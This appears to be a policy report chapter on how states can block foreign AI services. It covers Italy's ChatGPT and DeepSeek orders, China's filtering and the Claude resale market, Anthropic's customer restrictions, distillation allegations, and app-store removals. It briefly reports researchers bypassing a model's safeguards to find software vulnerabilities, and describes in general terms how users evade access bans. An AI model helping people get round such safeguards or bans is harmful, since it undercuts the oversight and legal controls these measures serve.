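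Even without such a promise, a country must generally treat similar services from all WTO members equally well. Certification would break that rule by design, so the importing state would need an exception in either case.

### The security exceptions

A country could also cite national security as a defence, but only in certain circumstances. The WTO agreements on goods, services and intellectual property all allow a country to take action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". Trager and colleagues rely on this phrase, but the agreements follow it with a short list of circumstances, such as supplying armed forces, handling nuclear materials, and "war or other emergency in international relations". A separate clause covers duties under the United Nations Charter.

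The United States has long argued that each country may decide for itself whether the WTO's security exception applies. WTO panels have rejected that argument since 2019, when the panel in a dispute between Russia and Ukraine ruled that it could check whether an emergency existed. Russia won that case because relations between the two countries had collapsed in 2014. In December 2022, panels rejected American claims that security justified tariffs on steel and aluminium and labelling rules for goods from Hong Kong. The Hong Kong panel ruled that the exception required something close to a breakdown in relations between the countries.

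A weak AI regulator would hardly meet that standard, particularly in a friendly country. An importing state might have a better case after a serious attack using a foreign model, if the model's home government had refused to help. But certification is supposed to apply before any such attack, and to hold friendly and rival countries to the same requirements.

### What a ruling is worth

The Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019, because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges. A country that loses before a panel can appeal anyway, and the case then stops without a binding result. The United States filed such appeals after losing the steel and Hong Kong cases.

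Some WTO members, including China and the European Union, have agreed to send appeals between themselves to arbitrators instead. China could therefore obtain a final ruling if it challenged a European ban on its AI, but the United States could leave a challenge to an American ban unresolved by appealing.

Antigua won when the Appellate Body was still working, but gained very little. China would have more ways to retaliate and would not need to wait for a ruling to use them. If a panel found an AI scheme discriminatory, some of its smaller members might still hesitate to enforce it, because many of them rely on WTO rules when larger countries restrict their exports.

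### Which AI services depend on card payments

A gambling site has to take customers' stakes and pay out their winnings, but an AI service may not need any payment from its users. DeepSeek offers its chatbot free on its website and in its app, so a bank would have no payments to block.

Payment blocking would work best against a foreign company that sells subscriptions or API access directly to individuals and small firms. The card networks would first need a way to identify these companies, because AI providers generally share merchant codes with other sellers of software and online services. A new code for AI would still be too broad, because a website that offers DeepSeek V4 alongside American models would have the same code whichever model the customer used.

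If a customer subscribes through an app store, Apple or Google normally collects the money, so the bank sees a payment to an American company. The state would have to instruct the store rather than the bank. Large businesses often pay for API access by bank transfer, which carries no merchant code, but most of them would probably obey a clear ban even if their bank didn't block the payment.

A company that runs V4's downloaded weights on rented computers pays the cloud provider, not DeepSeek, and a customer who buys an American product that contains V4 pays the American seller. Banks could refuse every payment to DeepSeek without interrupting either use of the model.

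## Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Banks have no payments to block when a chatbot is free, so a state that wants to shut it out has to cut its connection to users. Italy's data protection authority ordered the companies behind ChatGPT and DeepSeek to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, which a chatbot can hardly avoid doing when it answers them. OpenAI obeyed in 2023 by closing ChatGPT to users in Italy, and reopened it four weeks later. DeepSeek replied in 2025 that European law did not apply to it. Its app disappeared from Italian app stores, but its website stayed open.

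### Four weeks without ChatGPT

On March 20, 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed names, email addresses and the last four digits of subscribers' payment cards. Italy's data protection authority opened an investigation, and on March 30 its president issued an urgent order against OpenAI. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the later decision on the case, says the authority suspected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training models on personal data and had not properly told people about it. The authority also objected that ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people and that OpenAI did not check its users' ages.

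The order required OpenAI to stop processing the data, and OpenAI complied by blocking visitors who appeared to be in Italy. It also offered refunds to Italians who had subscribed in March.

On April 11 the authority offered to suspend the order if OpenAI met nine conditions, seven of them by the end of the month. OpenAI had to publish a clear notice about training, for example, and let people object to the use of their data. It also had to ask users their age, and to correct false information about people or delete it if correction was technically impossible. On April 28 OpenAI reported that it had met all seven, and Italians got ChatGPT back the same day.

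The authority had more trouble with the two remaining conditions, which fell due after ChatGPT's return. One was a publicity campaign about the use of personal data in training. In May the authority complained that OpenAI had started the campaign without first agreeing its content with the authority, and in June it judged OpenAI's further plans inadequate. The other was proper age verification, for which OpenAI did not choose a supplier until late September. In December 2024 the authority announced a €15 million fine, which OpenAI said it would appeal.

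### DeepSeek says it is not in Italy

On January 28, 2025, the authority asked the two Chinese companies behind DeepSeek what personal data they collected, on what legal basis, and whether they stored it in China, according to Garante Privacy's press release *IA*. The companies replied the next day that they had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, and that the GDPR did not apply to them. They added that they had removed the DeepSeek app from Italian app stores.

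Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), the order that followed, records that the authority found the app gone from Apple's and Google's Italian stores but the website still accessible. DeepSeek was limiting new registrations, which it blamed on a cyberattack, but existing users could log in as usual.

The DeepSeek app disappeared before the order, apparently because the company withdrew it. The Italian authority therefore did not have to ask Apple or Google to act, whereas a German regulator later did.

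The authority rejected DeepSeek's legal argument because the GDPR covers any company that offers a service to people in the EU, wherever the company is, and people in Italy were using DeepSeek. The authority also found that DeepSeek had a privacy policy only in English, had appointed no representative in the EU and stored data in China without the required safeguards. It ordered the companies to stop processing the data of people in Italy immediately, and warned them of fines and criminal penalties. Unlike OpenAI, DeepSeek received no list of conditions for resuming service in Italy.

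The order covers DeepSeek's app, website, software and "related services", which probably include the API. The authority did not report testing whether the API still worked, and it did not tell any internet company to block the website.

The order has no end date, and it is unclear whether the privacy regulator has since tried to enforce it against the website. Italy's competition authority evidently believed that people could still use the chatbot, since in June 2025 it opened a case against DeepSeek for failing to warn users clearly that its answers could be false. It closed the case after DeepSeek promised better warnings. DeepSeek was willing to change its service for Italian users even though it had told the privacy regulator that it was not in the Italian market.

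### Blocking by the provider

When someone opens ChatGPT, OpenAI receives their internet address. Internet companies get their addresses in blocks, and commercial databases record roughly where each block is in use, so OpenAI can look up the address and refuse the request if it comes from Italy. A provider can also check the phone number on an account and the country where the payment card was issued. It can read the conversation, and because it knows which model is answering, it can withdraw one model from a country and leave another running.

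A provider has more trouble with users who connect through intermediaries. A virtual private network (VPN) sends the user's traffic through a computer in another country, so the provider sees only that computer's address. The provider can refuse connections from addresses it knows belong to VPN companies, or use the payment card to determine the user's country, but someone with a free account may not have given it a card.

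Other companies' products are a bigger gap, because the authority acted only against ChatGPT and not against every product that used an OpenAI model. During the ban, an Italian developer ran PizzaGPT, a website that passed visitors' questions to an OpenAI model through the API. GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant that used OpenAI's technology, also kept working.

### Blocking by internet companies

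If a provider refuses to act, the state can order its residents' internet companies to block the service. The cheapest method is to interfere with the domain name system, the directory browsers use to look up a website's numerical address. Most people use the directory run by their internet company, which can make it return no answer or the address of a warning page. Users can get around this in a minute or two by choosing another directory, such as Google's, in their settings.

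Italy has used this method against unlicensed gambling sites since 2006. Its blocklist has grown to more than 10,000 names, partly because a blocked site can reopen under a new one.

Internet companies can also discard all traffic to a site's numerical address, so that changing directories no longer helps. But unrelated websites often share an address. In February 2024, Italy's new system against pirated football broadcasts blocked an address belonging to Cloudflare, a company that delivers other companies' websites, and cut off unrelated sites along with the target.

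A more precise method is to read the website's name as the connection begins. Websites now encrypt nearly everything they exchange with a user, but the browser usually still sends the site's name unencrypted. Filtering equipment can cut the connection when it detects a banned name, as China's does nationwide. A newer form of encryption hides the name too, but many websites do not use it yet.

An internet provider knows who its customers are and usually which sites they visit, but it can't read their conversations with a chatbot. It can block DeepSeek's chatbot and API separately because they have different web addresses. It can't tell which model a customer is using on a website that offers several, so it would have to block the whole site or leave it alone. If a customer uses a VPN, the provider sees only an encrypted connection to the VPN's server. The state could order providers to block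 VPNs, but many businesses need them for remote work.

Blocking DeepSeek's own addresses also does not block copies of its models on other people's computers. By the time of the Italian order, the American company Perplexity was offering DeepSeek's R1 model from servers outside China. This was an improvement from a privacy regulator's perspective, because users' questions no longer went to DeepSeek, but it would evade a certification scheme, because the model would still come from an uncertified country.

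### What the ChatGPT ban did to programmers

Within three weeks of the ban, the economists Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) estimated in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* that the output of Italian programmers had fallen by about 50% in the first two business days. They used data on 8,193 users in Italy, Austria and France from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared activity on the Monday and Tuesday before the ban with activity on the Monday and Tuesday after it, then subtracted the Austrian and French change from the Italian one to remove the effect of anything that affected all three countries equally, such as the approach of Easter.

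The 50% figure refers only to releases, which are versions of a program published for others to install, and only to users who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile. On an average day about 2.4% of these users published a release, and the ban reduced that by 1.2 percentage points. Their total activity on GitHub did not clearly change, and users who listed no organisation showed no clear effect. The effect on releases disappeared over the next three business days. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggested that programmers had briefly lost time looking for ways around the ban.

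In 2024, Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced the paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*. They tracked more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison and looked at four working days on either side of the ban. They dropped releases as their main measure in favour of broader ones, such as whether a user had produced any of several kinds of output that day. The 50% fall no longer appears in the results. They found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of Italians' output, except that users became less likely to close an issue, which usually means resolving a reported problem. The chance of doing so on a given day, about 1.4% on average, fell by 0.45 percentage points.

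Less experienced users, whose accounts dated from 2017 or later, did slightly better without ChatGPT. They were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two business days, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky think ChatGPT's answers at the time contained errors that beginners struggled to notice, though they concede the tool may simply have distracted them.

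In *Beyond Code* (2025), Bonabi, Bana and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about beginners. They followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks, including the four weeks of the ban. Italian users' output fell by 6.4% during the ban, and output from the newest quarter of them fell by 15.2%. More experienced users' output did not change significantly.

Bonabi and colleagues argue that four days are too few to show the effects of losing ChatGPT. But they also found a fall of 8.7% in the first week, while Kreitmeir and Raschky found no overall fall, so the short period can't fully explain the disagreement. The two teams also chose different comparison countries and defined beginners differently, but neither difference obviously explains why one team found that beginners gained and the other found that they lost.

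The overall loss was therefore probably small, and far below half. A sudden ban could cause a larger loss today because programmers now hand whole tasks to AI. But they also have more models to switch to than in April 2023, when ChatGPT was five months old and had few rivals in Italy.

### How Italians got around it

Both versions of Kreitmeir and Raschky's paper report the same figures on evasion of the ban. They found that Google searches about VPNs in Italy rose, compared with other EU countries, by 52 points on April 3, the first working day after the ban, and by an average of 21 points over that week. The scale runs from 0 to 100 and measures search interest relative to its peak, not the share of people searching.

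They also looked at Tor, a free network that hides a user's location by passing traffic through several computers. The number of Italians using bridges, unlisted entry points that are harder to block, rose by roughly a tenth that week, while the number using ordinary entry points barely changed.

Bonabi and colleagues repeated their analysis using only the first week of the ban, assuming that few people would have adopted a VPN by then, but interest in VPNs had peaked almost at once. If many of the programmers in their data still had access to ChatGPT, the true effect of losing it was larger than they measured.

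Bolici, Varone and Diana (2024), in *Unpopular Policies, Ineffective Bans*, analysed 15,005 Italian posts on X about ChatGPT and found users helping one another to bypass the ban. Their list of the 25 fastest-rising Google searches related to ChatGPT includes several for free VPNs and one for PizzaGPT. The sample of posts probably overrepresents evasion, because the researchers included "VPN" and "block" among their search keywords. VPN companies also published usage figures, but those are best treated as marketing.

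None of this research shows how many Italians gave up. Installing a VPN takes little skill, but a casual user who can get similar answers from another chatbot has little reason to bother. Skilled users can also connect to the API through a server abroad or, with an open-weight model, run their own copy. Kreitmeir and Raschky note that many organisations forbid VPNs and Tor on their devices and networks, so a ban can remove a model from a large company's offices even if its employees can still use it at home.

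### Why OpenAI obeyed and DeepSeek did not

OpenAI had no office in the EU in March 2023, but it had a representative there, had paying subscribers in Italy and wanted to sell to European businesses. Defying Italy would also have risked similar orders elsewhere, since the EU's privacy regulators set up a joint task force on ChatGPT two weeks after the ban. DeepSeek had no representative in the EU, offered its chatbot free and gave away its models. It lost little by withdrawing its app, since its website stayed open.

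This fits the pattern of Clearview, which ignored European fines because it had nothing in Europe for regulators to seize. But OpenAI also had an easier way back into Italy, because it could satisfy the authority by changing notices, forms and settings it controlled. DeepSeek would have had to accept that EU law applied to it and deal with the storage of data in China, and the authority had not told it what would be enough.

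A company from an uncertified country would be in a worse position than OpenAI or DeepSeek, because only its government could earn the certificate. The Mexican airlines waited almost 28 months for their government to regain its safety rating, whereas OpenAI knew within two weeks what it had to do to return to Italy. A provider that could do nothing to shorten its exclusion would have less reason to cooperate, so the importing state would have to rely more on penalties, or on having its own internet companies block the service.

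## China's exclusion of foreign AI services, and the suppliers that refuse Chinese customers

China blocks foreign chatbots on its network, and the leading American developers also refuse Chinese customers. In Italy in 2023, only the supplier blocked ChatGPT. Despite both barriers in China, many companies and programmers there still use American models, mostly through middlemen who resell access. American developers find it much easier to switch a model off for everyone than to keep out Chinese customers, as Anthropic did in June 2026 after an order from the US government.

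### What a public AI service needs in China

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on August 15, 2023. According to AGORA's translation (2023), they cover anyone who offers generative AI services to the public in mainland China, including through an API. They exclude companies, universities and laboratories that develop or use AI without offering it to the public.

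An early draft would have made every provider apply for a security assessment before launch. The final version requires one only for services "with public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities" (Library of Congress, 2023), but that phrase can cover almost any chatbot open to the public. According to Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) in *Cybersecurity 2026*, the provider files its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, and separately files the AI service itself with the CAC's provincial office.

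The rules cover political content as well as safety. Providers must uphold the "Core Socialist Values", and under February 2024 guidance from a Chinese standards committee, a model should refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions.

By the end of February 2026, 796 services had completed the filing, according to Digital Policy Alert. Another 481 applications had only registered with a local office, a shorter route open to products that call an already filed model through an API. Every live product must display the name of its model and its filing or registration number. A Chinese user can therefore look up which model an app contains, unlike the American customs officer inspecting the hospital scanner.

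The rules do not ban foreign models as such, but if a service from abroad breaks them, the CAC tells other agencies to take "technical measures" against it, which PwC reads as a legal basis for blocking. Before the rules took effect, regulators had already told Tencent and Ant Group, two large Chinese technology companies, not to offer access to ChatGPT, Nikkei Asia reported in February 2023.

### The network filter and the local partners

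China blocks websites by directory, address and name together, on the main links between its networks and the rest of the world. It also tries to detect and block VPNs, which Italy did not attempt.

The filter has always had exceptions, such as the approved international lines that multinational companies can lease. In *IV. Evading the Locknet*, Batke and Edelson recall that the skier Eileen Gu posted on Instagram while competing for China at the 2022 Beijing Olympics, and that another user asked her why millions of mainland Chinese could not do the same.

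The Chinese government also seems somewhat tolerant of programmers who want American AI. Qian writes in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* that the government is not especially motivated to stop them, although selling unregistered AI services is illegal. China is therefore a weaker test of whether a state can block foreign AI than it first appears, at least for technical users.

Chinese companies have a large market mostly to themselves. Cao (2026) reports official figures that 602 million people in China used generative AI in December 2025, 142% more than a year earlier. Blocking foreign rivals may have contributed to this growth, but the growth might have happened anyway, because Chinese developers offer free chatbots that work well in Chinese.

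Foreign companies usually use a Chinese model to offer AI in China. A senior CAC official told the Financial Times in November 2024 that a foreign company seeking approval for its own model would face a long and difficult process unless it worked with a local partner. Samsung had already put Baidu's AI into phones it sold in China, and in February 2025 Alibaba's chairman confirmed that Apple would use his company's AI in Chinese iPhones. An importing state could accept the same arrangement, which admits foreign phones but excludes foreign models and requires the manufacturer to pay for maintaining two versions.

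Downloaded weights get past the filter more easily. Hugging Face, the model library, has been unreachable from mainland China without a VPN since 2023, but Chinese sites host copies of many of its models. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted one of Meta's Llama models, even though Meta's licence forbade military use.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic refuse Chinese customers

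OpenAI never included China among the countries it serves, but for a long time it enforced this restriction lightly. According to *OpenAI Blocks China and Elsewhere*, OpenAI had apparently been answering API requests from unsupported countries. In June 2024 it warned developers in China that it would cut them off from July 9. Alibaba and Zhipu, two Chinese AI companies, immediately invited those customers to switch to their models (BNN Bloomberg, 2024).

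The warnings also reached a developer who was trying to obey the policy. The Decoder reports that about 5% of the developer's traffic appeared to come from China or Hong Kong, apparently because part of the software ran on Cloudflare's network. OpenAI did not say which API key was responsible, so the developer had to work out the cause alone.

OpenAI's cut-off did not apply to Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud. Microsoft said at the time that eligible business customers in China could still use the models through data centres outside the country. A state that orders a provider to leave its market would have to extend the order to the provider's distributors.

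Anthropic tightened its rules in September 2025 because Chinese companies had been using its Claude models through subsidiaries in other countries. In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), the company argues that Chinese law can compel these companies to share data or help the intelligence services wherever they operate. Anthropic also wanted to stop them from distilling its models. It now refuses to serve any organisation controlled through ownership from an unsupported region, including any that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from such regions.

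Indirect ownership can be awkward to calculate. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60% of a Singapore holding company, which owns 60% of a software firm in London. Multiplying the shares gives the Chinese company 36% of the London firm, yet it can outvote the other owners of both companies. Anthropic would probably still refuse the firm, because the 50% figure is only one example of the control it forbids. But Anthropic would have to find out who owns the holding company, which may be difficult if that company is private.

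An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the rule would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some customers for a government photo ID and a live selfie. Osawa reported in *Anthropic’s ID Verification Imperils Chinese Founders* that large Chinese technology firms and start-ups had been getting around the company's restrictions until then.

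A provider has to infer where a customer is from several signals, none of which is conclusive.

| Signal | What it shows | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | Roughly where the connection comes from | A VPN or reseller shows its own address, and an honest customer's software may run in another country |
| Payment card | Where the bank that issued the card is | The account holder may be paying for somebody else, and a free account needs no card |
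| Telephone number | Which country issued the number | Brokers sell foreign numbers |
| Company ownership | Whether an excluded company controls the customer | Private companies may not publish their owners |
| Photo ID and selfie | Who verified the account | Another person may use the account afterwards |

Anthropic's latest policy, in force since November 12, 2026, bases eligibility on where users live and who owns their company, not on citizenship. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* found that some users reported losing their accounts after verifying their identity with a Chinese passport, while others kept theirs. Anthropic may be treating the passport as evidence of residence, which would wrongly exclude Chinese citizens who live abroad.

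### The resale market

Large Chinese companies have used their foreign offices to get access to Claude. Ant Group gave employees corporate Claude accounts through an internal network connected to its Singapore company, according to people cited in OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude*. Chang (2026) writes in *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* that ByteDance, TikTok's owner, also found ways around the rules, and that Anthropic had stepped up its detection in response.

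Individuals and smaller firms tend to buy access from resellers that Chinese developers call transfer stations. A transfer station runs a server outside China that passes a customer's requests to the American provider and returns the answers. The customer pays in Chinese currency and needs neither a VPN nor a foreign card. The provider sees only the reseller's account and address.

Qian found that this access usually costs 70–90% less than the official price. Resellers charge so little partly because they split flat-rate subscriptions among customers and exploit discounts, and some may use accounts opened with stolen cards. They also keep customers' questions and the model's answers, which are useful for training other models. Chinese developers told her that some resellers sell these records, but she could not verify this.

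Closing a reseller's accounts rarely puts it out of business. Different suppliers obtain accounts, run the servers and find customers, so the reseller can buy more accounts. Qian argues that each new check has created a trade in ways around it. To pass photo checks, suppliers either use AI forgeries or recruit people in poorer countries to verify accounts in person. These people may later find that somebody has used their identity for fraud.

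No one has measured the whole market, but two sources give some indication of its size. The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* reported that six of about 30 tenants in one ordinary Beijing office building were selling access to Claude, according to an occupant. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined papers from two leading 2024 AI conferences and found that 21 of the 92 research projects that used commercial models through an API had used at least one unofficial reseller.

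Anthropic's accounts give a rough upper limit on its revenue from Chinese customers. TMTPost's *Claude封号简史*, a Chinese history of Anthropic's account bans, cites the company's share prospectus and reports that 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found in breach of its terms. On revenue of about $33 billion, that is $1.65–2.31 billion. Some of those customers were not Chinese and had broken other rules. But the figure also leaves out any resellers that Anthropic has not yet caught.

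### Do resellers deliver the model they sell?

An audit by Zhang and colleagues suggests that resellers often don't supply the model they advertise. The team found 17 resellers whose services appeared in 187 research papers, then tested three of the most popular in detail, checking eight models at each.

The test identified a model by comparing its answers to carefully chosen questions with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 failed, and another three gave answers noticeably unlike the official version's. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through Google's own API but about 37% through the resellers.

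A poor score alone does not prove that a reseller swapped the model, because a badly run service can also give worse answers. Zhang and colleagues allege that a reseller misstated its model only where the answers also matched a specific different model, and that match is itself probabilistic. The three resellers may also not be typical of the other 14. If a reseller did swap the model, its customers would have little recourse, since nobody could verify who ran 15 of the 17 services.

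Some people who think they have evaded Anthropic's or OpenAI's block are therefore using a weaker model. The same practice would be a problem for an importing state, because a reseller could advertise a certified American model and secretly supply a cheaper uncertified one, and its customers would break the ban without knowing. The regulator could check for this by running the same kind of provenance test, which works through an API and does not require the weights.

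### The advisory of September 2026

American officials worry more about Chinese developers that train their own models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation, than about individual programmers. According to Just Security, OpenAI has disclosed that DeepSeek employees wrote code to collect outputs from OpenAI's models and used third-party services to disguise their requests. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, told a Senate committee that there was "strong evidence" of Chinese companies distilling American models (Toner, 2026). The White House made a similar accusation in April, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

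On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI published advisory AA26-251A on distillation by Chinese developers. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies allege that these six companies drew billions of tokens from American models over millions of requests, starting no later than the end of 2024, and probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

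The requests came through the developers' own APIs, cloud companies, legitimate services that offer many models, and transfer stations. The companies also shared premium subscriptions among teams of programmers. When a provider blocked one route, the companies' software automatically switched to another. The agencies say Moonshot even collected significant data from Fable 5, which Anthropic had released three months earlier, well after it introduced its ownership rule and photo checks.

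Parts of the advisory are hard to reconcile with the public record. The agencies write that DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among others, to train its V3 and R1 models between late 2024 and mid-2025. But DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 the following month. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 in September, so their outputs could only have gone into later versions of V3 and R1. The list for Moonshot also includes an open-weight OpenAI model, which anyone could download without evading any restrictions.

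The agencies also call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development. The volume they report is not enough to tell whether this is true. Ten billion tokens would be less than 0.1% of V3's training data, but developers use far less data in the last stages of training, where they teach a model to reason or write code. DeepSeek reported about 800,000 examples in one such stage for R1, so a few billion well-chosen tokens could make a real difference there.

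The agencies recommend that American developers look for unusual patterns of use, share their findings with each other and with cloud companies, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. Altered answers would make stolen data less useful, but they would also harm honest customers whom the provider wrongly suspected, and who might not notice.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

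Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both are the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while only selected cybersecurity partners could use Mythos. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered the company to withhold both from all foreign nationals. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees.

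The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company could not reliably check nationality in real time (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The photo checks it had introduced in April covered only some customers, and a business customer's API key identifies the paying company but not the employee using the model.

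On June 26 the department let certain American organisations and their foreign staff use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned worldwide the next day, after an absence of almost 19 days. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future models and report malicious activity, according to a letter described by DW. The department kept the option of reimposing the order.

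Anthropic also added a filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it blocks harmless programming requests more often than before. The company maintains that the danger was small. In its tests, several less capable models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but if the result is right, an attacker who lost access to Fable could have used a Chinese model instead.

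The order's legal basis was uncertain. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that Congress was still considering a bill to give the Commerce Department power over remote access, which suggests the department may have lacked it. An American customer with employees in Canada sued. The government never published the order, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* criticized this for leaving industry and the public to guess at the threat.

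There is no good estimate of what the interruption cost. Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had access to the model it was withdrawing. The law firm Baker McKenzie advised companies to plan for the sudden loss of a model and reported renewed calls in Europe for home-grown AI. Shares in the company behind Z.AI rose by more than 30% the following Monday, according to Fortune (2026), though it had also just released a new model. The company's announcement of that model pointedly mentioned frontier models that "can suddenly become unavailable".

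The government could remove Fable within hours because Anthropic controlled access to every copy and had to obey American law. The removal harmed Americans because the government used nationality as the test and gave no notice. A state could avoid most of that harm by excluding users by location and giving the provider a month to prepare, but it would still need a provider that obeyed.

### What a democracy could copy

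The display rule is the easiest part of China's system to copy. A democracy could keep a public register of models and require every AI product to name the one it uses, without adopting China's political tests. Honest sellers would then have to learn where their models came from, and a regulator could check suspicious products with a provenance test. Sellers would have some extra paperwork, but less if products built on a registered model needed only a short registration, as in China.

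Blocking by the provider would be harder to reproduce. Anthropic chooses to refuse Chinese customers, yet it still earned a good deal of money from people it was trying to keep out. Under a certification scheme, the importing state would be asking a company such as DeepSeek to turn away customers it would rather keep. Stricter identity checks would also require millions of law-abiding users to hand over their documents and photographs.

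Demand for resold access might be lower, however. Chinese developers go to the trouble of using Claude because they think it is better than what they can use legally. Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, according to Just Security. If a country banned Chinese models but kept American ones, its programmers would have little reason to use a reseller except to save money. If it banned both, many more people would have a reason to evade the ban.

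National filtering would be the hardest part to copy. The equipment is expensive, and to stop VPNs as well, a state would have to monitor everyone's connections. European courts would probably object to crude versions. In 2012 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Turkey had violated freedom of expression by blocking all of Google Sites, a free hosting service, to stop access to one page. A democracy could more easily prosecute resellers, who need to advertise and collect payments, without prosecuting their customers.

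China's 2023 rules do not cover a company that runs downloaded weights for its own staff, so a democracy that banned this would be regulating private AI use more strictly than those rules do.

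## App stores: DeepSeek in South Korea and Germany, TikTok in the United States

A country that does not want to filter its whole network can instead order Apple and Google to remove an app from their stores. These stores supply most of the apps on phones outside China, and either can drop an app in one country within minutes, but getting them to do so is harder. South Korea got DeepSeek's app removed from both stores in February 2025 by asking DeepSeek. In Germany, both stores refused to remove the same app when a regulator reported it as illegal. A US law threatened the stores with enormous penalties for carrying TikTok, but the president declined to enforce it for a year.

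### What the stores control

Almost every smartphone runs Apple's iOS or Google's Android. In most countries, an iPhone owner can get ordinary apps only from Apple's App Store. Android phones accept apps from other sources, but most people use Google Play, which comes installed on nearly all Android phones sold outside China. Both stores show customers the catalogue for the country set in their account.

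The stores can act fast. In August 2026, Apple removed the messaging app Telegram after child sexual abuse material was discovered and restored the app 40 minutes later, according to *Telegram kurzzeitig aus dem App Store verbannt* (Mel, 2026).

Removing an app from a store stops new downloads and usually updates, but it does not delete the app from phones that already have it. Kaspersky's antivirus program became less useful once the updates stopped. A chatbot app stays useful longer because the model runs on the provider's computers, and DeepSeek can switch users to a better model without updating the app. An installed copy may keep working until a new version of iOS or Android breaks it or DeepSeek stops supporting it.

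The website also stays available, as it did in Italy. Android users can install the app from a file on the developer's site or from another store, such as Samsung's. Android and iPhone users can also change the country on their store account, though they may need a payment method from the new country.

European competition law has weakened Apple's control. Under the Digital Markets Act, Apple has had to let people in the EU install apps from rival stores since March 2024. In July 2026 it lost a court challenge to the "gatekeeper" status that is the basis for this duty (Mel, 2026, *Apple scheitert vor EU-Gericht*). Apple still checks and signs the apps in rival stores, so a state could order it to withhold its signature. Google may gain a similar power over Android. In August 2025 it announced that developers would have to verify their identity even for apps that users install directly, starting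 in four countries in September 2026.

### South Korea: 72 days without downloads

About 1.2 million people in South Korea used DeepSeek's app in the last full week of January 2025, making it the country's second most popular chatbot after ChatGPT, according to the analytics firm WiseApp. On January 31 the national privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, asked DeepSeek what data it collected and how it handled that data. DeepSeek appointed a Korean representative on February 10 and soon conceded that it had paid too little attention to Korean law.

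The regulator expected the repairs to take a while and recommended that DeepSeek suspend the app in the meantime. DeepSeek agreed, and downloads stopped in both stores at 6 p.m. on February 15. People who already had the app could keep using it, and the website stayed open. The regulator advised users not to enter personal information.

On April 24 the regulator reported that DeepSeek had sent users' data to companies in China and the United States without telling users or getting their consent. The data included whatever users typed into the chatbot, which went to Volcano Engine, a cloud company owned by TikTok's owner, ByteDance. DeepSeek had stopped sending that text on April 10. The regulator told DeepSeek to have that text destroyed, establish a legal basis for sending data abroad and publish its privacy policy in Korean. During the investigation, DeepSeek had added an age check and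 a way for users to keep their conversations out of training. Downloads resumed on April 28.

The usage data do not reveal how much the suspension reduced use of the app. Mobile Index, another analytics service, estimated that its daily users in South Korea had already fallen from about 190,000 on January 28 to about 75,000 on February 4, eleven days before the app left the stores. Many people had presumably tried it once out of curiosity, and several ministries had blocked it on their own computers. Anyone who simply compared January with March would blame the suspension for a decline that began before it. (WiseApp and Mobile Index use different methods, so their figures are not comparable with each other.)

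DeepSeek could meet the Korean demands by itself. Korean law allows companies to send personal data abroad largely on the basis of notice or consent, so DeepSeek mostly had to change its documents, its settings and what it shared with Volcano Engine. The suspension therefore improved DeepSeek's conduct without improving Chinese regulation.

### Germany: a notice that both stores rejected

On May 6, 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, told DeepSeek to withdraw its apps from the German stores, stop transferring data to China, or meet the GDPR's conditions for those transfers (Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection, 2025). The EU has not issued an adequacy decision for China, so DeepSeek would have had to show that Germans' data were protected there about as well as in the EU, even though Chinese authorities have wide powers to demand data from companies. DeepSeek refused.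 The Edge Singapore reported that Kamp could have fined the company but decided not to because she would have been unable to collect the money in China.

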